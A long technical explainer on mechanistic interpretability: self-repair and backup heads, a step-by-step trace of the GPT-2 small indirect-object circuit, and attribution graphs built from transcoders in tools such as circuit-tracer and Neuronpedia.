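The word "backup" suggests a spare part that switches on when the main one fails. Ahmad and colleagues argue that nothing switches on. They asked four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters whether statements were true or false, and found one or two neurons in each that carried more than half of the verdict. Then they weakened those neurons' signal in steps and measured what 81 later neurons and other directions contributed at each step. A spare part should do nothing until the signal gets weak enough and then jump in. Instead, most contributions followed a straight line:

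$$E(\lambda)=\text{own}+\gamma\lambda$$

$E$ is what the later part contributes to the right verdict, and $\lambda$ is the amount of signal left, on the scale described earlier. The slope $\gamma$ is a fixed property of that part. If $\gamma$ is negative, the part opposes the main neurons in the normal run too. Weakening the main neurons weakens this opposition, so the part appears to help. As the team weakened the signal and then reversed it, one neuron in Gemma 2 9B went from lowering the score for the right verdict by 2.1 to raising it by 3.9.

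The line fitted 68 of the 81 parts, and 52 of these had a negative slope. Normalisation explained at most 4.5% of the compensation the team checked. On the Mary task in GPT-2 small, seven of the ten heads the experiment could reach followed the line, and all seven opposed the signal. This is good evidence against a sudden switch. However, the team had selected the 81 parts because their weights promote or suppress words about truth, so opposition may be less common among other parts. Rushing and Nanda concluded that self-repair is noisy and probably has several causes, and the mixture in GPT-2 XL also suggests more than one cause.

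### Switching parts off together

Because of self-repair, a small drop after switching a part off doesn't prove that the part is useless. Other parts may have compensated for its loss, or it may be a backup that wasn't needed. Gong and colleagues prove that a perfectly dormant backup and a useless part can have the same activation, the same gradient and the same drop of zero, so no score based on those three numbers alone can distinguish them. Both of the Transformer Debugger's rankings are scores of this kind.

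The only way to find such a part is to switch off the main one first. With $\text{drop}(i,j)$ for the drop when both parts are off, the interaction between them is

$$I(i,j)=\text{drop}(i,j)-\text{drop}(i)-\text{drop}(j)$$

Suppose Mary's lead is 3.0. It falls to 2.7 with the main head off, stays at 3.0 with the backup off, and falls to 0.6 with both off. The single drops are 0.3 and 0, but the joint drop is 2.4, so the interaction, the part that the single drops don't account for, is 2.1.

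Parts that work in sequence have the opposite pattern. In the three-node model used earlier to compare the two rankings, zeroing the early head alone lowers the logit difference by 2.8, and zeroing the relay neuron alone lowers it by 3.0. Zeroing both lowers it by only 2.8, less than half of the sum, because the relay neuron is already at zero once the early head is zeroed.

Both the backups and the MLPs of GPT-2 small behave like the first example. Gong and colleagues found that zeroing the three name movers and the eight backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the drops from zeroing each one alone. Wang and colleagues found that the model still did well on the Mary task with any one MLP layer after the first knocked out, but couldn't do the task at all with all of those layers knocked out.

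Testing every combination of heads is impossible, since 144 heads already make 10,296 pairs. Gong and colleagues instead switch off a known group of heads, leave it off, and test every other head in turn. They rank each head by how much larger its effect is than in the normal run. They measure the change in the model's whole output, so the method needs no distractor. With the three name movers off, 141 heads remain, and the procedure takes 284 runs per prompt.

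Given one of the eight known backups and one other head, this ranking put the backup higher 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best score based on the normal run alone. When the team instead switched off other groups of three heads that did about as much damage as losing the name movers, the figure fell to 40%, worse than guessing. So the backups respond to the loss of these particular heads and not to disruption in general, which is consistent with the size-matched controls in the image model. When the team switched off the name movers and froze the heads it had found at their normal outputs, so that they couldn't compensate, the logit difference fell sharply.

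A user of a browser tool can do a rough version by hand by switching off the strongest heads together and keeping them off while retesting a few dozen of the parts that looked unimportant. But the user has to choose the first group, and this method won't reveal backups for heads left out of it.

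## A worked case: tracing who received the drink in GPT-2 small

OpenAI demonstrated the *Transformer Debugger* on the task of working out who received the drink. Two of its four videos cover name mover heads, the attention heads that copy "Mary" into the output. The ten steps below follow a similar search. The head numbers and most of the measurements come from Wang and colleagues, who worked in code and averaged their results over many sentences. A browser user works on one sentence at a time and can repeat only some of their work. In their notation, 9.6 means head 6 in layer 9, both counted from zero.

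### 1. Choose a prompt the model gets right

The user types "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" and checks that "Mary" is the top prediction. In *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026), GPT-2 small got 79.7% of prompts of this kind right. Wang and colleagues' figure of 99.3% is for different prompts, and the right name only has to beat the wrong one to count as a success. If the user keeps only the prompts that succeed, the resulting circuit may not explain what happens in the failures.

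The model may favour one of the names, so the user should also try the prompt with Mary as the giver. The answer should then change to "John", though the correct name's lead may be much larger or smaller. In one of the sentence pairs from TransformerLens, Dan leads Sid by 1.72 when Sid gives the apple, but Sid leads Dan by 5.28 when Dan gives it.

### 2. Set the target and the distractor

The target is " Mary" and the distractor is " John", both with a leading space, because GPT-2 has different tokens for a word with and without the space. Each name should be a single token, as all 100 names on Wang and colleagues' list were. If a name splits into pieces, the logit difference uses only its first piece.

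Every score now compares these two names, so the search won't explain the whole task, even if we give the circuit a name like "indirect object identification".

### 3. Sort the nodes by direct effect

It helps to write down some guesses before looking at the table, and TransformerLens suggests two. Attention heads might bring both names to the final "to", where an MLP layer deletes "John", in which case MLP neurons should have large direct effects. Alternatively, a head might attend only to "Mary" and copy it, in which case the large direct effects should come from heads.

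The results support the second guess. In the TransformerLens prompts, nearly all of the direct effect comes from attention, and most of it from layer 9. Attention in layers 10 and 11 lowers the logit difference overall.

Direct effects alone can't establish that the MLPs don't matter. The earlier knockout of every MLP layer except the first lowered the average logit difference to −1.1. Knocking out just the first MLP layer also reversed the preference. A tentative explanation from TransformerLens is that later layers read the first MLP's output as if it were part of the word's starting vector.

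Wang and colleagues measured direct effects with path patching, which needs code. For each head, they did the following:

1. Run the model on the original sentence and on a version with three unrelated names.
2. Give the head its output from the second version, and hold every other head at its original output.
3. Recompute the MLPs and the logits, and record the change in the logit difference.

Their direct effect therefore includes routes through later MLPs, which the debugger's score leaves out. It also compares the head's output with its output on another sentence, rather than with zero. The strongest heads should be much the same under either method, but the scores won't match.

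### 4. Pick out the name mover heads

Three heads stood out for raising Mary's lead: 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0. Two others, 10.7 and 11.10, lowered it substantially.

In the TransformerLens prompts, head 9.9 has a direct effect of 2.99, and the whole logit difference is 3.55. The head's effect equals 84% of that difference but a smaller share of the positive effects, which add up to more than 3.55 before the negative heads reduce the total. The negative head 10.7 alone multiplies the odds of the wrong name over the right one by about seven.

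The two negative heads belong in the circuit even though they work against the answer, "Mary". Wang and colleagues call them negative name movers because they attend to names in the same way as the name movers, but lower the logit of whatever name they attend to. The team speculates that these heads hedge the prediction, which would lower the training loss when the model is wrong.

These heads also act on tokens that aren't names. When a sequence of random tokens was repeated, they lowered the score of the token due to come next. Following later work by McDougall and colleagues, Ahmad and colleagues call 10.7 a copy-suppression head, which is probably the better label.

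### 5. Read what they attend to

The debugger scores each attended word separately, which shows how much of head 9.9's effect comes from "Mary". Wang and colleagues found that the name movers put an average of 0.59 of their attention on the right name, but attention alone doesn't show that they move the name itself.

To test for copying, Wang and colleagues first compared attention with output over 500 examples. The more a head attended to a name, the more it raised that name's logit, with a correlation above 0.81. They then calculated what each head would write if it gave all its attention to a single name, and converted the result into scores for each token in the vocabulary. For each of the three name movers, that name was among the top five tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. When they reversed the sign of the output, the negative heads scored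 98% and an average head scored 12%.

The second test requires access to the head's weights. Someone using a browser tool can approximate it by decoding the head's output into tokens for several sentences. If the top token changes from "Mary" to "Tom" when the names change, the head is very likely copying.

### 6. Ablate them

Setting head 9.9 to zero at the final "to" would remove its direct effect of 2.99 and leave a logit difference of about 0.57 if nothing compensated. The logit difference measured in TransformerLens was 2.92, so the drop was only about a fifth of the direct effect.

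The gap comes from self-repair, so the small drop doesn't rule out head 9.9. The notebook lists every head's direct effect again after the ablation to show which heads compensated. Head 10.7 became less negative by about 1.0, and 10.10, a backup head, added about 0.8. Browser users can check for the same thing by sorting the table again after each ablation and looking for nodes whose scores have changed.

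### 7. Ask why they attend to Mary

So far we have traced the answer to heads that attend to "Mary", but we haven't explained how they pick the right name. An attention score depends on a key from the word attended to and a query from the word attended from, here the final "to". In GPT-2, each position receives information only from itself and earlier words, so nothing computed at "Mary" or the first "John" can reflect that John appears again later. If the repetition makes a head attend more to "Mary" than to the first "John", that information must reach the head through its query.

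The *Transformer Debugger* can trace a head's attention score for a given word, but here tracing only "Mary" could miss relevant nodes. The score is the value before the softmax turns it into a share of attention. A node that lowers the score for "John" gives "Mary" a larger share but leaves the score for "Mary" unchanged, so this trace would miss it. Tracing the score for the first "John" as well can show which nodes lower it.

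Wang and colleagues used path patching on the name movers' queries and found four important heads: 7.3, 7.9, 8.6 and 8.10. When they replaced these heads' input to the queries with the heads' output on the three-name sentences, the name movers attended more to the first "John" and less to "Mary". They therefore called the four heads S-inhibition heads, where S stands for the subject, John. From the final "to", these heads put an average of 0.51 of their attention on the second "John".

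Changing the answer takes several of these heads. *The price of knowing how a network computes* (2026) tested this with pairs of prompts that differ only in which name repeats, copying the outputs of chosen heads at the last position from one prompt into the other. The best single head scored 0.073 on the paper's measure of success, and the best pair scored 0.466. The smallest set to reach the paper's threshold of 0.9 was three of the four S-inhibition heads. Someone testing these heads one at a time in a browser might therefore dismiss all of them.

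The name "S-inhibition" suggests a message such as "avoid John". Wang and colleagues found that the heads mostly convey a location. They built sentences in which the position of the first "John", the identity of the repeated name, or both were changed, and copied the S-inhibition heads' outputs from these into the original sentence. The results roughly fit

$$\text{logit difference}\approx 2.31\,p+0.99\,t$$

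where $p$ is 1 if the heads signal the original position and −1 if they signal the other name's position. The value of $t$ is 1 if they signal the original repeated name, 0 for an unrelated name and −1 for the other name. Reversing only the position gives −1.32 by the formula, and the measured value was −0.99, so the model now preferred John. Reversing only the name gives 1.32, and the measured value was 1.77, so Mary still won.

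Separating the two signals requires code and a set of matched sentences, because "avoid John" and "avoid the fourth word" look the same when you have only one sentence in a browser.

### 8. Find what detects the repetition

The S-inhibition heads signal where the first "John" is, although they attend mainly to the second, so some earlier heads must have brought that information there. These earlier heads have no direct effect because they write at an earlier position, so the user has to find them by tracing connections back from the S-inhibition heads. Wang and colleagues did this by patching into the values, which determine what a head copies. They found four heads of two kinds.

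Two of them, 0.1 and 3.0, attend from the second "John" to the first. Wang and colleagues call these duplicate token heads. The other two, 5.5 and 6.9, attend to "went", the word after the first "John". In a one-sentence search, this looks like a mistake, and TransformerLens describes it as mysterious before identifying the heads as induction heads. An induction head finds an earlier occurrence of the current word and attends to the word that followed it, usually to predict that the same word will follow again.

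Induction heads depend on previous token heads, in this case 2.2 and 4.11. At "went", the previous token heads record that the preceding word was "John". When "John" appears again, the induction heads can match it to that record. Here the circuit uses the induction heads' output as a pointer to the first "John", not to predict "went". Wang and colleagues didn't work out how the induction heads produce the pointer.

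To check these roles outside the task, the team gave the model 100 random tokens followed by the same 100 again. Heads 2.2 and 4.11 scored highest for attending to the previous token. The two duplicate token heads were among the top three at attending to a token's earlier copy, and the two induction heads were among the top five at attending to the token after that copy. Anyone can run a crude version of this test in a browser by typing a string of nonsense words twice and looking at the attention patterns.

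The team also checked that these four heads supply the position signal. Replacing their outputs with those from sentences with an altered position lowered the logit difference by at least 88% as much as patching the S-inhibition heads did. Using outputs from sentences with a different name in the same position had less than 8% of that effect. This is good evidence about what the heads pass on, but the team didn't examine the duplicate token heads' weights to confirm how they detect a match.

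A later experiment supports the focus on the second "John", at least in this model. *Transformers converge to invariant algorithmic cores* (2026) removed a limited set of directions carrying the task information, either at the repeated name or at the final token, and measured performance on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. In GPT-2 small, performance was 0.52 after removal at the repeated name and 0.83 after removal at the final token. In five other models, removal at the repeated name alone left performance between 0.76 and 0.88, so the information seems to be less concentrated at that position in those models.

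### 9. Write down the circuit

A browser user who had followed the strongest connections this far might have about a dozen heads. Wang and colleagues' published circuit has 26, in seven classes:

| Class | Heads | What the heads do |
|---|---|---|
| Previous token | 2.2, 4.11 | Record at "went" that the word before it was "John" |
| Duplicate token | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | Attend from the second "John" to the first |
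| Induction | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | Attend from the second "John" to "went" |
| S-inhibition | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | Carry the signal to the final "to" and turn the name movers away from "John" |
| Name mover | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | Attend to "Mary" and copy it to the output |
| Negative name mover | 10.7, 11.10 | Attend to "Mary" and lower its score |
| Backup name mover | 9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2, 11.9 | Become more important when the name movers are off |

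GPT-2 small reportedly uses a three-step algorithm: find the names in the sentence, discard any name that appears twice, and output the one that is left.

That description simplifies the evidence. The team included three of the heads in the table (0.10, 5.8 and 5.9) because they influence the S-inhibition heads' keys, but calls them "fuzzy" because their attention is diffuse. The algorithm also has no step for the negative heads.

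Which heads belong to the circuit depends partly on the researchers' choice of cut-off. The eight backup heads are those outside the other classes whose effect exceeded 2% after the knockout, a threshold that Wang and colleagues describe as arbitrary. An earlier workshop version of their work counted 28 heads. According to TransformerLens, one revision added head 9.0 and removed head 11.3. The choice of backup heads makes little difference to how the circuit behaves, but a user comparing a hand-built list with the published one should know that the published list has changed.

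The circuit also contains no MLPs. The team left them running normally throughout, so the 26 heads don't fully explain the computation. The debugger's table does include neurons, and a neuron's absence from the published circuit isn't a good reason to discard it if it has a large effect.

### 10. Try new names and word orders

Trying new names shows whether the circuit depends on something particular to Mary and John, but changing the order of the names is just as important. In "When Mary and John went to the store", Mary is both the right answer and the first name, so a head that always attends to the first name would look like a name mover. In "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to", a true name mover should still attend to Mary, who is now the second name.

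Wang and colleagues used 15 sentence templates, each with the names in both orders. A browser user can't average over that many, but the eight prompts in the TransformerLens notebook were enough to find the main groups of heads. A head's exact rank is likely to vary between prompts, so it's more useful to check whether its role stays the same. The notebook's analysis at first missed the backup heads and several minor ones, so failing to find a head in a short search is weak evidence that it plays no part.

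If the circuit rejects John because his name appears twice, mentioning Mary twice should make the choice harder. Wang and colleagues tested this by inserting a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" before the one about giving. The average logit difference fell from 3.55 to 1.23, and the model ranked the wrong name higher 23% of the time. When they inserted a similar sentence about John as a control, the difference rose slightly to 3.64, and the model ranked the wrong name higher only 0.4% of the time.

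This is encouraging because the prediction was about sentences the team hadn't used to find the circuit, and anyone can repeat the test in a browser. However, the team concedes that someone could have thought of these sentences without knowing about the circuit. The S-inhibition heads also attend to the second "Mary" in these sentences, which the published account doesn't cover.

None of these tests would justify applying the circuit to another model. In *A Walkthrough of Interpretability in the Wild*, Nanda's list of open problems includes GPT-Neo, a model of the same size that does the task by combining MLPs.

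### What to record

Another person should be able to repeat the search without guessing at any of the choices. For the search above, a minimal record might look like this:

| Item | Example entry |
|---|---|
| Prompts | The full text of every prompt tried, including those the model got wrong, and whether a start-of-text marker came first |
| Target and distractor | " Mary" and " John", with the leading spaces |
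| Ablation | Zero, at the final "to" only; 9.9 alone, then 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 together |
| Cut-off | Opened every node with a direct effect above 0.1 in either direction |
| Discarded branches | Asked what drives the S-inhibition heads' queries; found nothing large |

The start-of-text marker is easy to miss. TransformerLens adds one because it often makes the model's behaviour more stable, although GPT-2 wasn't trained with it, so a user who leaves it out may get somewhat different scores. The cut-off in the table is only an example. The user should choose one before opening the nodes, because it is tempting to stop as soon as the listed nodes fit an appealing explanation.

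Discarded branches are the part people are most likely to leave out. Wang and colleagues report that they found no significant direct effect on the S-inhibition heads' queries, and none on the induction heads' queries at the second "John". Reporting these null results saves the next person from repeating the searches and shows where the team looked, which a diagram of the finished circuit can't do. The entry for a browser search should distinguish nodes the user tested and found to have no effect from nodes the user never opened.

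The record should also state which heads the user knew about beforehand. This circuit is so well known that finding it again is a weak test of a search method. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) reproduces a language model's answer that lists many of the heads from memory. The answer credits the circuit to Anthropic, although Wang and colleagues did the work mainly at Redwood Research. It also wrongly describes head 10.7 as suppressing John; the head lowers Mary's score. A user who copied a chatbot's answer like this into the notes as a finding would get the sign of the head's effect wrong. The direct-effect column in the debugger shows the correct sign.

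## Graphs that link features across layers

Tracing the Mary circuit by hand takes many separate searches, because the user must pick a node, find what fed it, and repeat the search for each result. An attribution graph links all the active features for one prompt in a single calculation. The prompt's tokens appear at the bottom of the graph and the predicted token at the top. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes Anthropic's version of the method, which extends earlier work by Dunefsky and colleagues.

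### Why transcoders make the links linear

An SAE reconstructs a model's activations at one place in the model. If a tool links SAE features in different layers, the signal between them usually passes through an MLP. The MLP's neurons respond nonlinearly, so the strength of the link depends on their other inputs.

A transcoder avoids this problem by predicting the MLP's output from its input, using a few active features out of many. Each feature has an encoder vector, which reads the residual stream before the MLP, and a decoder vector, which the feature adds to the residual stream afterwards. The nonlinear step therefore happens inside each feature rather than between features.

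A per-layer transcoder imitates one MLP. Ameisen and colleagues mainly used a cross-layer transcoder, whose features each read at one layer and write to the output of that layer's MLP and every later one. With $a^{\ell'}$ for the activations of the features that read at layer $\ell'$, the predicted MLP output at layer $\ell$ is

$$\hat y^{\,\ell}=\sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell}W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell'\to\ell}\,a^{\ell'}$$

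A cross-layer transcoder shortens the graph because models often strengthen the same concept over several layers. It can represent that concept with one feature, while per-layer transcoders need a new feature at each layer. In graphs of one prompt for an 18-layer research model, the average path from the prompt to the output had 2.3 steps with a cross-layer transcoder and 3.7 with per-layer ones.

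Two nonlinear steps remain between one feature's output and the next feature's input: attention and normalisation. The method holds the attention patterns and the normalisation scales at their values from the run. A head with a fixed pattern only takes a fixed weighted mix of earlier positions, and normalisation with a fixed scale only divides by a constant. The link, or edge, from a source feature $s$ to a target feature $t$ is then

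$$A_{s\to t}=a_s\;e_t\cdot\big(J_{s\to t}\,d_s\big)$$

where $a_s$ is the source's activation, $d_s$ is its decoder vector and $e_t$ is the target's encoder vector. The matrix $J_{s\to t}$ carries the source's output to the target's layer and position, through the residual stream and the fixed attention heads. A cross-layer feature has a different decoder vector for each layer it writes to, so its edge is a sum of such terms. Routes through other features have their own edges.

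The total input to a feature, $h_t$, is the sum of its incoming edges:

$$h_t=\sum_s A_{s\to t}$$

An invented example shows how this works for a feature that promotes the word "Austin":

| Source | Activation | Effect per unit | Edge | Share of absolute total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| "Texas" feature | 4 | 0.6 | 2.4 | 46% |
| "Say a capital" feature | 3 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 29% |
| "Houston" feature | 2 | −0.3 | −0.6 | 12% |
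| Unexplained remainder | – | – | 0.7 | 13% |

The edges into the "Austin" feature add up to 4.0. Suppose the feature activates only when its total input is above 2. Without the "Texas" feature, the total would be 1.6 and the "Austin" feature would switch off, losing all 4.0 of its activation rather than just the 2.4 on the edge from "Texas". The edges are an exact breakdown of the original run, but they can't always be used to predict what happens when someone changes that run.

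### Filling the gaps and pruning the graph

Replacing every MLP with transcoder features gives a substitute for the model, which Ameisen and colleagues call the replacement model. Their largest one for the 18-layer model chose the same next token as the original on about 50% of test prompts. (They tested only prompts that the original got right with less than 80% confidence, so the easiest cases are missing.)

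To study one prompt, researchers add the difference between the real and predicted MLP outputs back in at every layer and position. These corrections appear in the graph as error nodes. With them and the fixed attention patterns, the substitute model's activations and output exactly match the original's. The method guarantees this match, so it isn't evidence that both models reach the answer in the same way.

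Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges. The software therefore estimates each node's influence on the output and removes the weakest nodes. It takes the absolute value of each edge and divides by the total coming into the target, as in the last column of the table. It then multiplies these shares along each path and adds up the paths. With $A$ now standing for the matrix of shares, the total over all paths is

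$$B=A+A^2+A^3+\cdots=(I-A)^{-1}-I$$

If the "Austin" feature supplies half of the input to the final score for "Austin", the "Texas" feature gets 23% of the influence through that route. The "Houston" feature gets about 6%, even though it works against the answer. A high influence score therefore doesn't show whether a feature supported the answer or worked against it.

By default, the software keeps the nodes that account for about 80% of the influence. This typically leaves one node in ten and about one edge in 500. For one prompt about an acronym, raising the threshold to 95% increased the number of nodes from 55 to 236. A user who prunes heavily to get a readable diagram may therefore lose minor routes.

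### From a prompt to a test in the browser

Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced the public release on 29 May. Two participants in Anthropic's fellowship programme, Michael Hanna and Mateusz Piotrowski, developed the library, called circuit-tracer. Decode Research, the team behind Neuronpedia, built it into the website. A user works through the following steps:

1. Enter a prompt and generate a graph. By default, the library traces back from the ten most likely next tokens, or from fewer if those make up 95% of the probability.
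2. Adjust the pruning until the graph is small enough to read.
3. Click on features to see what fed them, what they fed and which texts activate them most, then label them.
4. Pin the important features to a smaller diagram and group those with similar roles into supernodes.
5. Strengthen or suppress a feature or supernode and see whether the output changes as expected.

The last step, testing a graph, required code until August 2025, when users became able to do it in the browser interface. Lin (2025) announced the change in *Collaborating on Circuits, New Graph Features, and a Fellowship Opportunity*.

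Like the LM Transparency Tool's diagram, the graph doesn't use a distractor, so it mixes the model's reasons for naming a capital city with its reasons for naming Austin in particular. People who use the library in code can trace a logit difference instead.

A typical example is the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is". A model could answer "Austin" by working out that Dallas is in Texas, or from a memorised association between the two cities. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) found evidence of both in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial Anthropic model. In the graph, "Dallas" features activated "Texas" features, and "capital" features activated features for saying the name of a capital. The "Texas" features and the features for saying a capital both led to features that promote "Austin".

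The team chose its labels and groups before testing them. Suppressing the "Dallas" group weakened the "Texas" group but left the "say a capital" group largely unchanged, and the model named other state capitals. Suppressing the "say a capital" group made the model answer with something other than a capital. When the team suppressed "Texas" and activated "California" features from a similar prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento".

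The last test is the most persuasive, because a direct association between Dallas and Austin wouldn't explain "Sacramento". In the browser, Lin suppressed the "Texas" group and got "Albany", the capital of New York. When he suppressed the "capital" group instead, he got "Texas". Arora and colleagues found evidence of the same intermediate step in groups of neurons in Llama, so the finding doesn't seem to depend on using transcoders.

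### Two case studies in a small open model

Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025), in *circuit-tracer*, repeated the Dallas experiment on Gemma-2-2B, using a cross-layer transcoder with 2.5 million features. They found a "Texas" group in the graph and a "California" group in a second graph for Oakland. They then multiplied the activations of the "Texas" features by −4 and set the "California" features to ten times their original values. The probability of "Austin", originally the top answer, fell from 44.1% to 8.7%, and "Sacramento" became the top answer at 30.3%.

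The other case study used the Spanish prompt "Hecho: Michael Jordan juega al" ("Fact: Michael Jordan plays"). The graph had separate groups of features for basketball and Spanish. The model normally continued with "baloncesto en la NBA". When the team set the Spanish features to −2 times their original values throughout the text, it continued with "basket for the Boston Celtics". The language changed while the sport stayed roughly the same, which is consistent with the graph, but this is only one sampled continuation.

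An intervention that sets a feature to ten times its normal activation can push the model into a state that would never occur in ordinary use. Ameisen and colleagues also often had to set features to negative multiples of their normal activation, because setting them to zero did too little. They suspect that their features capture only part of each mechanism. The experiments therefore show that these features can control the answer, but they are weaker evidence that the features determine it at their normal strength.

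The test's setup also makes some apparent confirmations almost certain. Ameisen and colleagues usually hold the MLP outputs at precalculated values up to a chosen layer, and they keep the attention patterns fixed throughout. Suppressing "Dallas" is then almost certain to weaken any feature with a strong direct edge from it, because the intervention repeats the calculation that produced the edge. Later effects, such as whether the change reaches "Austin", are more informative. The team also tried several layer ranges and usually reported the one with the largest effect, which probably makes the results look somewhat stronger.

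### A known circuit, partly recovered

Researchers can test the method more directly on a circuit they already understand. Hanna, Liu and Variengien studied how GPT-2 small completes sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17", where a sensible answer must be greater than 11. They found MLP neurons that lower the scores of earlier years and raise those of later ones, and the boundary shifts with the starting year.

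Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* describes an attempt to recover this circuit. The team trained a cross-layer transcoder with 589,824 features and made a graph for the 1711 sentence. It took the 16 features with the largest effects for each of the ten most likely answers, then varied the starting year across about 100 sentences and measured which answers each feature promoted.

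The graph did lead to relevant features. Most of the activity ran from the starting year to the final position, and features that promote larger numbers ranked highest. But one of the strongest features promoted numbers above 60 almost regardless of the starting year, so it would favour "62" even for a war that began in 1790. Another feature had an effect only for starting years from 6 to 14, and a third only for 11. These look more like entries in a table than a general comparison.

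Several of the features had no clear counterpart in the earlier account. One promoted even numbers after odd starting years, and its top-activating texts included the "and" in "pros and cons". Another promoted multiples of five, and a fairly influential one promoted small numbers, the opposite of what the task requires.

The attempt is better described as a partial recovery, because a "greater-than" circuit mainly has to explain how the answer depends on the starting year, though Goodfire regards it as a successful replication with some intriguing differences. The team chose its features from a single prompt, whereas the original study combined many, and it didn't group similar features. Either choice could have made the result messier. The team also notes that its measure of a feature's effect on the answers was designed for ordinary model components and may not suit cross-layer features.

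### How closely the substitute follows the model

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave satisfying insight for "about a quarter of the prompts" they tried. Their published examples are successes, and even those cover only a small part of what the model does. A graph made in the browser for an arbitrary prompt is therefore more likely than not to be unhelpful, particularly since the public transcoders are for other models.

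Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic also compared graphs with interventions more systematically. Over 20 prompts, they ablated every feature in the graph and measured the change in later features. The size of the change had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the influence shown in the graph. This is high enough for choosing which features to test, but too low to rely on any single edge. Some of the agreement is probably built in, for the reason given above.

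The substitute also becomes less accurate over more layers. When the team disturbed both models in the same way, the effects one layer later pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the differences grew over the following layers. The substitute matched the direction of the effects better than their size. Other things being equal, a short chain in a graph is therefore more believable than a long one.

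Cross-layer features can also hide real steps. For the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", per-layer transcoders gave a chain of seven "Copenhagen" features, which the cross-layer version replaced with features in layer 1. The shorter graph is much easier to read, but the longer one also showed "Copenhagen" and "Denmark" features strengthening each other. If the original model does this too, the shorter graph is wrong about how the model reaches the answer.

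Each graph also describes only one prompt. *The Circuit Analysis Research Landscape*, a joint report from August 2025 by Lindsey, Nanda, McGrath and others, compares graphs to traces of a program's execution. A graph can show how a model adds 57 and 39, but not directly how it adds any two numbers. Other researchers have evidence that models represent numbers along a helix and add them with a kind of trigonometry, but attribution graphs instead show many features for particular combinations of digits. The transcoder may produce the right outputs while breaking up the structure that lets the model's method work for any two numbers.

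### What the graph leaves out

Error nodes can hide the most important part of a computation. They feed other nodes but have no inputs of their own, so any path traced back to one ends there. In one example graph for the 18-layer model, features and prompt tokens accounted for 61% of the end-to-end influence on the output, and errors accounted for the rest. Errors are worse on unusual text. When Ameisen and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a request for malware with scrambled spelling and capitals, almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers couldn't trace why the model refused.

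Like the debugger's rankings, the graph misses features that affect the output by being off. Claude 3.5 Haiku has features for being unable to answer, and features for familiar names such as Michael Jordan suppress them. Ameisen and colleagues found the suppressed features by comparing a prompt about Jordan with one about an invented person, Michael Batkin.

A more basic problem is that the graph treats attention patterns as fixed. Its edges include the information that heads move between words, but they don't explain why a head attended to one word rather than another. For a passage that mentions "Aunt Sally" and later ends in "Aunt", the graph links the earlier "Sally" to the predicted "Sally". It omits the important step, in which an induction head finds "Sally" because "Aunt" came before it. Similarly, on a multiple-choice question, the graph can show the model copying the letter "B"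 without showing how the model identified B as the correct answer.

For the sentence about Mary and John, a graph of this kind could show information about "Mary" reaching the final "to", but it would miss the S-inhibition heads' effect on where the name movers attend. That effect is most of the explanation for why the model chooses Mary. The *Transformer Debugger* is better for this question, although its attention scores are approximate.

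### Adding attention to the graph

An attention score is a query multiplied by a key, so when several features contribute to each, the score splits into pairs:

$$\Big(\sum_i q_i\Big)\cdot\Big(\sum_j k_j\Big)=\sum_i\sum_j q_i\cdot k_j$$

Here $q_i$ is what feature $i$ contributes to the query, and $k_j$ is what feature $j$ contributes to the key. With 100 active features at each position, each score in one head involves 10,000 feature pairs, so a tool has to rank pairs as well as features.

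OpenMOSS, a team at Fudan University, added attention to the graphs by replacing the attention layers too. *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes the replacement, which has thousands of small heads, only a few of which are active at a time. Each head can write in only one direction, so its role should be easier to identify than that of an ordinary head that performs several functions.

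Neuronpedia offers these graphs for Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model from Alibaba. According to Neuronpedia's *Circuit Tracing with Interpretable Attention*, the small heads appear as triangles alongside the usual circles for transcoder features. When the user selects a triangle, a panel lists the features that most influenced where the head attended, individually and in query–key pairs. This fills the largest gap in the original method. However, attention now also comes from a trained substitute, which can differ from the model's own attention.

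Retraining a model can also make its attention easier to trace. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) retrained GPT-2 so that most of its attention connections had no effect. In ten graphs, including some for the Mary task, accounting for 90% of the attention behind an edge took about one-sixteenth as many pairs of positions and fewer than a third as many heads as in the original model. But the resulting graph explains the retrained model, which may not solve the task the same way as the original.

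### Supernodes depend on the person drawing them

A readable diagram also depends on how the user groups the features. When a model had to complete the acronym for a made-up organisation, the National Digital Analytics Group, three features responded to "Digital" in different forms and contexts. Ameisen and colleagues treated the three as one supernode because only the initial D mattered for the acronym. This is reasonable, but it relies on a judgement about the task that isn't in the graph. Another user might group the same features by topic and draw a different circuit.

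Some grouping is hard to avoid because individual features are often too narrow. Ameisen and colleagues wrote 12 prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during", and no feature was active on all of them. A group called "say 'during'" may therefore contain different features on different prompts. The team tried automatic clustering, but no method could produce all the groups they needed for their explanations.

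Labels can also mislead the person choosing the groups. In a study of addition, the team thought a feature represented any sum ending in 5, but it was specific to adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9. They were able to correct the mistake by checking the feature on every pair of two-digit numbers. Most topics can't be checked this completely, so users have to rely on new prompts and interventions.

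The post *automated circuit interpretation via probe prompting* describes a way to reduce the manual work by measuring how features respond to related prompts and grouping those that behave alike. On two graphs about capital cities, the resulting diagrams had an average completeness score of 0.83. Completeness measures how much of the input to important nodes comes from features rather than errors. The score is encouraging, but it doesn't show that the groups have the right members or names.

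### Models available in 2026

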